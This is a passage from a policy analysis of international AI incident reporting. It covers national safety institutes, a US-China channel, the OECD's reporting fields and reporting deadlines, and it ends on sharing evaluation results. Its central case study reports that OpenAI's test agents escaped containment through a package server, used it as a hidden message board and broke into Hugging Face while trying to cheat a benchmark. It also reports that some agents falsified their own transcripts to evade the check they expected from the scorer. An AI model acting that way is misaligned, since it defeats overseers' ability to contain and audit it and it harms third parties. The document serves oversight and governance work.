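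Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed a body with a wider remit, a "technology stability board", with his G7 counterparts in September. BetaKit reports that it would regulate testing, evaluation and release, and include a way to report incidents. A board that decides on a model's release would be in a strong position to demand reports from the company, but the company would be less comfortable admitting mistakes to it.

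### Through a network of national institutes

AI safety institutes are natural intermediaries between developers and international bodies because their staff can understand a technical report and ask sensible questions about it. Their international network has so far concentrated on evaluation methods. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 9 November 2026) recognises that the network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions.

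They are more cautious about incidents. They see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and on early signs of serious harm between companies and government, between governments, or between AI companies. They do not list reporting to an international body, and they agree only to explore whether a new "cooperation mechanism" would help.

The declaration is the only one of these plans that companies signed alongside governments. The Dutch list has nine countries, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google, Meta and xAI are not on it. The list was still growing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists only six countries but one more company, Sakana AI, and four civil society signatories. By 23 November,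 French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Any government can stop its own institute from sharing, and so can developers, because institutes mostly depend on their consent and must respect its conditions. China is outside the network, so there is no obvious way for a warning about a failure at Alibaba to reach it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats such a network as a step towards an international AI agency. Institutes would first run evaluations and build up their network, then governments would develop safeguards through AI summits, and an agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections only after that. Two years after the paper, the institutes are still on the early steps.

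Singapore's proposal would suit this network or any other small group of willing countries. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made it on 28 October, at an online meeting that Stubb and Støre hosted for 22 countries and the European Commission to follow up on their September call. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* sets out the steps. Participants would join voluntarily and agree on common incident categories and on the information to share. They would then work out how to collect and exchange it securely, and use the results to find practical difficulties before considering anything wider.

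Wong's scheme would also take reports from users of AI models. Most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, he said, but governments and businesses that use the models also experience serious failures and near misses, many of which no existing rule requires anyone to report. A developer can't block a report from its customer. But customers' reports would often lack detail about causes, since a bank whose AI agent misbehaves can't inspect how the developer trained it.

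### Between two governments

The United States and China agreed on a private channel for AI incidents when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council used nearly identical words but kept "AI".

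Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen a week later and are expected to meet next at the G20 in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

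Specialists differ on which incidents would trigger use of the US-China channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a break-in like the one at Hugging Face had crossed from one country to the other, it would have met Triolo's criterion but quite possibly not Chan's.

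A policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, is more exact. Each government would report within 48 hours, through existing secure contact points, if an AI system caused any of the following:

- death or serious harm to more than one person;
- economic losses above $200,000;
- a serious breach of critical infrastructure, or its disruption for over an hour.

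The report would be a short summary that includes a model card (a standard description of the model) and describes the failure, its impact, whether the developer had contained it and any follow-up. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. The thresholds need revising because $200,000 is so low that officials would spend much of their time on ordinary fraud and software faults, while the theft of a model's weights might not count until someone used them to do damage.

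A private line helps most in preventing misunderstandings. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether they were under attack. A call from Washington would be far more useful to them than an entry in a registry. An agreement between the two countries would also cover most frontier developers.

However, either government can withhold a message, and a third country hears nothing unless one of them tells it. Australia would have learned nothing from this line about its own Medicare portal. Outsiders may not know what the two sides have agreed. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an understanding between Trump and Xi that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA found that it was not in any written statement from the talks.

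| Plan (2026) | Route it implies | Backers | Notable absentees | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway's call, 21 September | State | 20 countries and the European Commission, then 11 more countries | US, China; Britain at launch | Not binding; leaders met again on 28 October |
| US-China channel, September | Two governments | US and China | All other countries | In development on 12 November |
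| Scientists' letter, 13 October | Direct | 406 scientists | Governments | A proposal without legal force |
| Singapore's pilot, 28 October | Group of willing countries | Singapore | US and China had not joined the September call behind the meeting | A suggestion to 22 countries and the Commission |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Several, none to a global body | 18 leaders and 11 AI companies' heads, by Macron's count | US, China, Google, Meta and xAI on the Dutch list | Open to new signatures |
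| Bridgetown call, 23 November | State | UN and Barbados, as hosts | No sign of US or Chinese commitment | Guterres wants a framework within a year |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Probably state | Britain | Not yet open for signature | Burnham to outline his ideas at the G20 in December |

### A government can pass on only what it learns

Most of these plans cover how one country reports to others. Reporting from companies to their own governments is weak in the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin, writing in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, make this their main criticism of the US-China channel, because neither government can share information it has not obtained.

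No American federal law or regulation requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. In September six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord with the White House that commits them to finding and fixing security problems. But Lee and Hedlin point out that the accord imposes no duty to notify a regulator and sets no deadlines.

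The October demand for immediate disclosure only partly fills this gap because the White House task force behind it, the Super Intelligence Force, is not a regulator. Companies may well comply anyway because they want government contracts and a friendly administration. That gives the US government some information, but it is a poor basis for a promise to another country because the next task force may not demand disclosure.

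State laws help only a little. California can pass its incident reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. Even if it did so immediately, and the federal government then followed WHO's timetable of 48 hours to assess an event and another 24 to notify, a report filed on the last day of California's normal 15-day limit would reach an international body 18 days after the developer discovered the incident.

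A federal duty could cut that to four days. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most. It defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim made in an AI system's "national security case". If a developer had claimed that its agents could not reach the internet during tests, the first time one did would be a reportable incident, even if it caused no damage. The weakness of this definition is that a vague case would yield few incidents, so the agency would have to insist on specific claims.

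China has the opposite problem. Its government has ample power over technology companies, but no single agency is in charge of AI safety. According to Lee and Hedlin, oversight is divided among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the science ministry, the main economic planning commission and other bodies. Some of these lack technical staff. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal logs. A Chinese developer with an escaped agent may therefore not know which body to contact, and neither may an American official.

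Many leading Chinese models are also open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. After release, developers see much less of how people use or modify these models, so they may have nothing to report even if they are willing. User reports of the kind Wong described may be the only reports on these models.

China's gap looks easier to close, at least in principle, because Beijing could name one office as its national contact point and order companies to report to it. Lee and Hedlin suggest that the Cyberspace Administration define the reporting arrangements while technical bodies develop the evaluations. The United States would probably need Congress to act. In the meantime, every country could publish an address that someone monitors day and night, which would require neither a treaty nor a new law. Such an address would have given OpenAI a better place than a public inbox to send its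 warning about Medicare.

### The dispute over a global body

President Trump is the most powerful opponent of an international body for AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

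Supporters answer that countries can share reports without sharing rules. According to Arab48, Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales who signed the October letter, compares this to how the whole aviation industry learns from accidents, and says that cooperation on reporting need not mean one regulatory system for every state. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres also wants countries to share lessons from serious incidents without assuming a one-size-fits-all model. This is a good defence of Singapore's pilot but a weaker defence of the letter Walsh signed, because a body that sets industry-wide standards and receives compulsory reports is a regulator by most definitions.

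Trump's other reason, protecting the US lead over China, is harder to answer. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the September summit he told reporters the United States was well ahead of China and said, "I'm not looking to open it up". An account of how an agent escaped can reveal the model's capabilities to a rival. But a first notice can leave out most of that information, and by agreeing to the channel, Washington has accepted that some warnings are worth giving despite what they reveal.

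Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, sees less need for new institutions. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that she told Reuters in October that the AI Act was sufficient to address risks from rogue AI systems. Less than three weeks earlier, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of Virkkunen's Commission, had signed the September call for shared reporting. The Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, so the AI Office can demand reports from American and Chinese developers. No other authority outside those countries is as well placed to do this. But the Act protects Europeans, and the Office has no set route for warning countries such as Australia or Kenya. A near miss also doesn't meet the Act's definition of a serious incident.

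Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the scientists' letter. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than existential risks from AI. The letter's signatories partly agree with him. They say better confinement could have prevented some of the incidents, which they describe as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*).

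Incidents would still be worth reporting if LeCun is right, just as aviation authorities collect reports of engineering failures because another airline may be about to repeat them. But his view affects who should collect the reports. If an escaped agent is mostly a cybersecurity problem, reports could go to national cybersecurity agencies, which already have duty officers and contacts abroad. A new organisation would duplicate some of that. The Paris signatories lean this way when they propose to build rapid alert systems on existing incident-response arrangements.

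Singapore signed the September call, so Wong is not opposed to an international institution in principle, but in October he advised leaders not to start with an "elaborate new international architecture". His advice seems right for now. Nobody has agreed on categories or knows how many reports would arrive, and a treaty negotiated without the United States would leave out most of the companies that matter. A voluntary pilot would also lack the United States, and its results could mislead because the countries that join are likely to be those with the least to hide. The pilot would be a fair test of forms and secure channels, but it would not reliably show whether governments report things that embarrass them.

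The best argument for a global body is that it could spot similar failures at different companies, which neither a bilateral channel nor a regulator that sees only its own market can do. This would take a small office with good analysts and a secure database, which is much less than an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

### Which route suits which report

The most urgent reports are about accidents that another country could mistake for an attack. These should go directly from government to government, by telephone if necessary. The US-China channel is the right model, but the affected country must be included even if it is neither the United States nor China.

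With two changes, the state route suits serious incidents that have already crossed a border, such as an agent breaking into a foreign computer system. The developer should notify the affected country's contact point as well as its own, and either government should be able to inform the international body. When a frontier model's weights are stolen, the affected countries may not be known yet. The case for notifying the home government and the international body at the same time is strongest for such thefts, because an embarrassed government has a strong incentive to investigate quietly before informing the body.

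Companies can report near misses and counts of minor failures directly to the international body. These reports are useful in bulk but rarely justify a foreign ministry's time, and having officials clear each one would cause delay without adding information. A company could still withhold these reports, and would be allowed to if reporting were voluntary.

Evaluation results should go to the institutes, which can judge the method and keep the results secure. A finding that a model can help someone make a pathogen is dangerous in itself and means little without details of the test. Until China has a counterpart in the network, the two governments would have to exchange such findings through their own dialogue, where they already plan to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models.

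## Writing an incident report

A receiving body needs reports that cover the same points, so it can compare them, and that put the urgent facts first, so it can act in time. The OECD published a common set of reporting fields in 2025, and the EU and three US states have set reporting deadlines. The first serious test of both came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The OECD's 29 fields

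*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 fields for describing any AI incident. It started with 88 candidate fields from four existing schemes: the OECD's AI classification system, product recalls portal and incident monitor, and the AI Incident Database. It kept ten fields that appeared in at least three of the four schemes and added 19 to fill gaps.

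| Group | Mandatory fields | Optional fields |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is reporting; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system wrongly |
| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; which OECD AI principles are involved |
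| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; how widely the system is in use |
| Data (1) | None | Link to training data |
| Model (3) | None | Link to the model; usage rights; link to interaction between AI systems |
| Task (2) | None | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
| Other (3) | None | Actions taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

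Reporters choose many of the answers from fixed menus, which makes reports from different countries easier to compare. Severity, for example, has five levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so reporters can also use the form for near misses.

The date, the country, the system and its developer are all optional. This makes sense for a form that anyone can fill in, since someone harmed by a chatbot may not know which model it used. But a developer does know, and if it leaves the model's name blank, nobody can tell that two reports concern the same model. The OECD expects other bodies to make more fields mandatory where they need to, and an international body should require developers to fill in at least these four.

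The form also has no field for when the developer discovered the event or when it first told anyone. Hoefer points out that the times of the event, its detection and the notice are separate. The form also doesn't let reporters mark an answer as provisional, which matters because most early answers are.

### News reports and first-hand reports

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor draws on news outlets that the OECD selects partly by web traffic. Its entries include some of the same information as the form, such as severity, type of harm, industry and country. Perset and colleagues planned to open the monitor to submissions from the public and to label news stories with the new fields.

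A monitor that relies on news reports needs nobody's cooperation and can cover a company that would never report an incident itself. But it cannot find an incident before a journalist does, and journalists rarely see a developer's logs. The AI Incident Database has the same limits. Its entry on the Hugging Face break-in gives a single date, 11 July, and lists an "unidentified pre-release OpenAI model" among the systems allegedly involved. Only OpenAI could report the earlier warnings inside the company or what the agents had written to each other.

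### Deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires frontier developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies sign voluntarily, sets a deadline in days for each type of harm.

| Where | Type of incident | First report due | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Legal duty since 2 August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
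| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | January 2026 |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
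| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |

The EU reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes for critical infrastructure. The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches, which BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also describes, is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of a serious incident, which does not mention such breaches. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission has said these breaches count, but in non-binding guidance.

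California asks for much less than the OECD does. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a report must give the nature of the incident, its date and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential portal that both developers and members of the public use to file reports.

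### First notice, update and final report

In well-designed systems, companies file several reports on an incident, because a single deadline would force them to choose between speed and accuracy. In the first notice, the company describes what happened, who may be in danger and whom to call, and leaves blanks where facts are missing. It then sends updates to fill in the blanks and correct mistakes. In the final report, it explains the causes and what it has changed.

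Signatories to the EU code must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They must also keep their reports for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. California lets developers amend a report but does not require them to.

Aviation has the most developed version, in Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains ICAO's rules for investigating accidents. The country where a crash happens must promptly notify the other countries concerned, including those where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, even if some details are missing. For all but small aircraft, it sends a preliminary report within 30 days. The final report should follow within 12 months if possible. Otherwise, investigators issue an interim statement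 on each anniversary of the accident.

The sole purpose of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent future accidents. Investigators do not assign blame or liability, and any court case runs separately. Investigators have a right to examine the wreckage and flight recorders without the airline's permission. The other countries concerned can send representatives, which makes it harder for one government to protect its own airline or manufacturer.

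METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, has suggested similar stages for AI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a narrow first investigation would establish basic facts, such as which models were involved and what safeguards were active. A fuller one, which could take months, would look for causes in the model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

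### The break-in at Hugging Face

In summer 2026 OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. Some safeguards were switched off for the test. The agents were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package server. Some of them misused this server to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to get into its servers.

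OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives most of the dates below, and Hugging Face's statements supply the rest.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server | Around this time, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
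| 5–6 July | The server has crashed, and responders find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server software; the leaders in charge of incident response do not grasp the importance of the message board |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI does not yet realise |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects them and shuts them out |
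| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents | It does not know whose agents or which model |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI asks whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
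| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role | The public |

When OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether it was safe, OpenAI did not know that its own agents were the attackers. It found out almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its evidence.

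Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a good example of a first notice. It explained how the attackers got in, what the company had shut down and what users should do. It also said that the company had not identified the AI model involved or finished checking whether the attack affected customers' data. Analysing the attack was harder than the company expected, because commercial AI models refused to process logs full of real attack commands. It therefore ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Any organisation that expects to report within a day should have a model ready that it can run itself for this work.

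Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline on 27 July and then corrected it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) lists changes to the stated length of the attack, the description of the datasets and the role of third parties. OpenAI was less forthcoming at this stage, publishing an update of seven bullet points on 28 July (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

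### Whom OpenAI told

OpenAI told JFrog about the software flaw on 6 July. It told Hugging Face about its agents' role in the attack on 20 July, and told the public on 21 July. It also notified the EU's AI Office and began notifying the owners of other services whose accounts its agents had used. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement.

California officials said the state's SB 53 did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services testified at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been physically injured, and the agents had acted during an evaluation. A spokesperson added that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom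 vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

Snow's conclusion was probably right on the facts then public. But on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, METR revealed that some of the agents had faked entries in their own activity records, which was reason to reconsider the law's clause on deception. The clause's exception for tests designed to provoke deception would probably not apply, because ExploitGym tests hacking. The state would still have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and small experiments with fake entries might not be enough. A developer or regulator that judges an incident only once, early on, can miss facts that would make it reportable, so each update should include a fresh check against the reporting trigger.

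### What METR found and could not examine

OpenAI invited two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

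About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way; ExploitGym's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the test's targets. The agents looked for a general way to cheat and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scoring worked. They already knew how to produce the correct answers, but wrongly expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

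This expectation led agents to research how to falsify their transcripts. Some found a way to show one command in the transcript while running another. Wijk and colleagues found such fakes in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler fakes.

The records also had more ordinary gaps:

- Resets of the agents' computing environments had erased small parts of many transcripts.
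- Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but could not exclude it.
- They saw no messages from the board that agents had used before OpenAI replaced the server on 6 July.

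There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the agents made errors and tended to accept the attackers' point of view. They add that the agents could have misled them deliberately, although they found no case of this.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions to examine, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the role of the benchmark. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security failure, how the behaviour arose in training or how well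 OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in their text.

So the investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did but almost none about what the company did. OpenAI partly filled this gap in its own report, published the same day, which disclosed the signals the company missed in May, June and early July and conceded that some could have prompted an earlier response. These admissions are more believable because they are against OpenAI's interest, but nobody independent has confirmed that it disclosed every missed signal.

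### Filling in the form

Suppose OpenAI had sent the OECD's form to an international body. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when it linked its agents to Hugging Face, a 24-hour notice would have been due on 21 July and a 15-day report on 4 August. The investigation effectively ended on 26 August. The table shows how OpenAI could have completed the main fields from what the two companies and METR had published by each date. The title and the name of the reporting party would have stayed the same. Asterisks mark mandatory fields.

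| Field | 24 hours (21 July) | 15 days (4 August) | End of investigation (26 August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description* | Models under test escaped and broke into Hugging Face, apparently for test answers | Same, with a detailed timeline from Hugging Face | About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| AI's relation to the incident* | Direct cause | Direct cause | Direct cause; staff also missed warnings |
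| Severity* | Incident (provisional); full extent UNKNOWN | Incident | Incident; no known deaths, injuries or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Type of harm* | Property; effect on customers UNKNOWN | Property, including some customer content | Same |
| Supporting material* | Both companies' first statements | Hugging Face's timeline; OpenAI's updates | Reports by OpenAI (37 pages) and METR (91 pages) |
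| Date of first occurrence | Weekend of 11–12 July; earlier events UNKNOWN | Same | 11 July for the break-in; agents first misused the package server on 20 April |
| Country | UNKNOWN for the affected servers | UNKNOWN | Servers in four cloud regions; countries UNKNOWN |
| System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release" model | The unnamed model is a research prototype; each model's share UNKNOWN | About 95% prototype, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
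| Amount of harm | UNKNOWN | Agents also used four accounts on other services; cost UNKNOWN | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face server workers and copied four private code repositories; cost UNKNOWN |
| Interaction between AI systems | Several models involved; messages between agents UNDISCLOSED | UNDISCLOSED | More than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board |
| Link to the model's training | UNKNOWN | UNKNOWN | OpenAI had trained the prototype to persist and collaborate; how the misbehaviour arose remains UNKNOWN |
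| Actions taken | Tighter controls; software maker informed | Prototype deactivated and locked away | Plan for containment, monitoring, training and incident response |

The 24-hour column has many blanks, but another government could have acted on it because it identifies the victim, one of the models and the fact that agents could escape through widely used software. Waiting to fill in the blanks would have delayed that warning by five weeks.

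A good form would make the reporter choose between "not known" and "known but withheld". In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 parts of its package server that agents were using as a message board, but it did not mention the board in its announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) or in the updates that month. It first described the board in public at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That was one day after the 15-day deadline would have passed. Other developers needed this information early because their own agents might have been doing the same thing.

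Two of OpenAI's early answers were also misleading. It called the model "pre-release", which suggested a product on its way to the public, and had to explain a week later that it never planned to release it. It was also too confident about the motive, announcing that the models had been after the test's solutions. Hugging Face drew much the same conclusion in a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Both companies were right that the agents wanted to cheat, but METR found that stealing answers was not the main aim. A first notice should leave motive blank or label it as a guess.

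Even the final reports differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14. An international body would need someone to spot such differences and ask about them.

### Would GovAI's recommendations have helped?

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, makes seven recommendations and uses the Hugging Face case to argue for them. Readers can use the timeline to check what each recommendation would have changed.

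Two changes would widen the duty to report, one by including near misses and the other by including incidents in training, evaluation and internal use. Together they would have made the server compromise of 5 July reportable. A 72-hour deadline would then have required a report by 8 July, and the EU's five-day deadline would have required one by 10 July, both before the break-in began on 11 July. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

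An early report would more likely have helped identify the attacker than prevent the attack. OpenAI's own responders knew about the compromise and still approved a restart, and an official reading a summary would probably have understood less than they did. But when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that unknown AI agents had attacked it, an analyst who already had OpenAI's report could have asked the company that day whether the agents were its own. The answer might have come up to four days sooner.

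GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. The case for this is strong because the gaps in METR's evidence came from routine operations as well as from the agents. The Commission's reasoning is similar. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that early signs of an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten before a company knows it needs them. Three requirements would have closed most of the gaps here. Developers should timestamp every action, copy logs continuously to a system that agents cannot reach, and save a full copy of any compromised server before replacing it. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage on 5 July, so the missing messages may still exist. A rule should therefore require companies to give investigators access to the data as well as keep it.

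The fourth recommendation is more reliable attribution, which means tracing actions to the agents responsible. Hugging Face could not tell which company's agents had attacked it. Inside OpenAI, many agents shared one set of credentials for the package server, so investigators could not tell from the credentials alone which agent had done what. Giving each agent its own credentials would be an easy fix for this internal problem. Identifying agents from outside the company is harder. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' internet traffic, but these agents used stolen credentials and went through other companies' services, which would probably have hidden it. Matching evidence between companies worked better, and an international body could do this routinely if first notices included technical details such as server addresses.

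Requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents would have made the biggest difference. METR's only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, and its findings were unflattering to OpenAI. But OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions and could have refused access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and say this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with legal powers like those under Annex 13 would not face that pressure. They could have started by asking why the test continued after the alert of 27 June.

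Such investigations also need people and computing power. Three experts with heavy AI assistance took six days to give preliminary answers to seven narrow questions. A small international office could not investigate every incident this way, so governments would have to reserve these investigations for a few cases a year. They should give investigators an analysis tool that does not run on a model they are investigating.

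GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours to protect companies that report early and candidly. That proposal is harder to judge from this case, because OpenAI disclosed a good deal without a safe harbour, but only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

The last recommendation is that developers should plan how to fix failures, that someone should check the fixes, and that other companies should learn from the failures. OpenAI's repairs in early July show why the check matters. The company blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access and restarted the tests on 7 July, but within about a day agents had reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI now says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's planned fixes, so it could not confirm this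 in its report. An outside team could test the claim by running the monitor on the July transcripts.

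## Sharing evaluation results

Incident reports describe things that have already gone wrong. Developers and institutes test many models before release, so sharing evaluation results can give people earlier warning. If a test shows that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software, hospitals have time to fix the software.

Evaluation results are harder to interpret than incidents. Whether OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers is a yes-or-no question, but a test score depends on the tasks, the number of attempts, the model's tools and whether its safeguards were on. In KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test's settings. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford University, adds that evaluations become less accurate as testers move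 from single models to systems of several agents.

Results can also be dangerous or valuable in themselves. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent is a set of instructions, and a criminal could use even a bare score to choose which model to try. Before the model is released, rivals can use the same score to judge how good it will be.

### Two questions before sharing

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes a way for the British and American institutes to decide what to give the rest of the international network. Sharing must first promise some benefit, such as trust between countries, more capable institutes or agreement about a risk. The institute then asks two questions:

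1. Does the information include anything proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
2. If it leaked, could it help others build more capable AI or increase risks to national security?

If both answers are a clear "no", the information is a "no brainer" and the institute shares it by default. A clear "yes" to either makes it "high trust" information, which the institute keeps from the network but might give privately to a close ally. Anything less certain falls into a "gray area", where the institute decides case by case.

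A test standard, meaning agreed rules on which models to test and how, is easy to share. It contains no company's secrets, and developers benefit if different countries expect similar tests. It is less clear whether detailed test methods should be shared, because they may include techniques for extracting dangerous knowledge from a model.

A pre-release result that the institute shares after release is also in the gray area. By then competitors can try the model themselves, so the score has lost much of its commercial value. But a detailed account might help people misuse a model that is now on sale, and the developer might resent the institute for sharing it without agreement.

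The same result is high trust information if it is shared *before* release. A leak could help business competitors and rival states. Developers might then stop cooperating with the institute.

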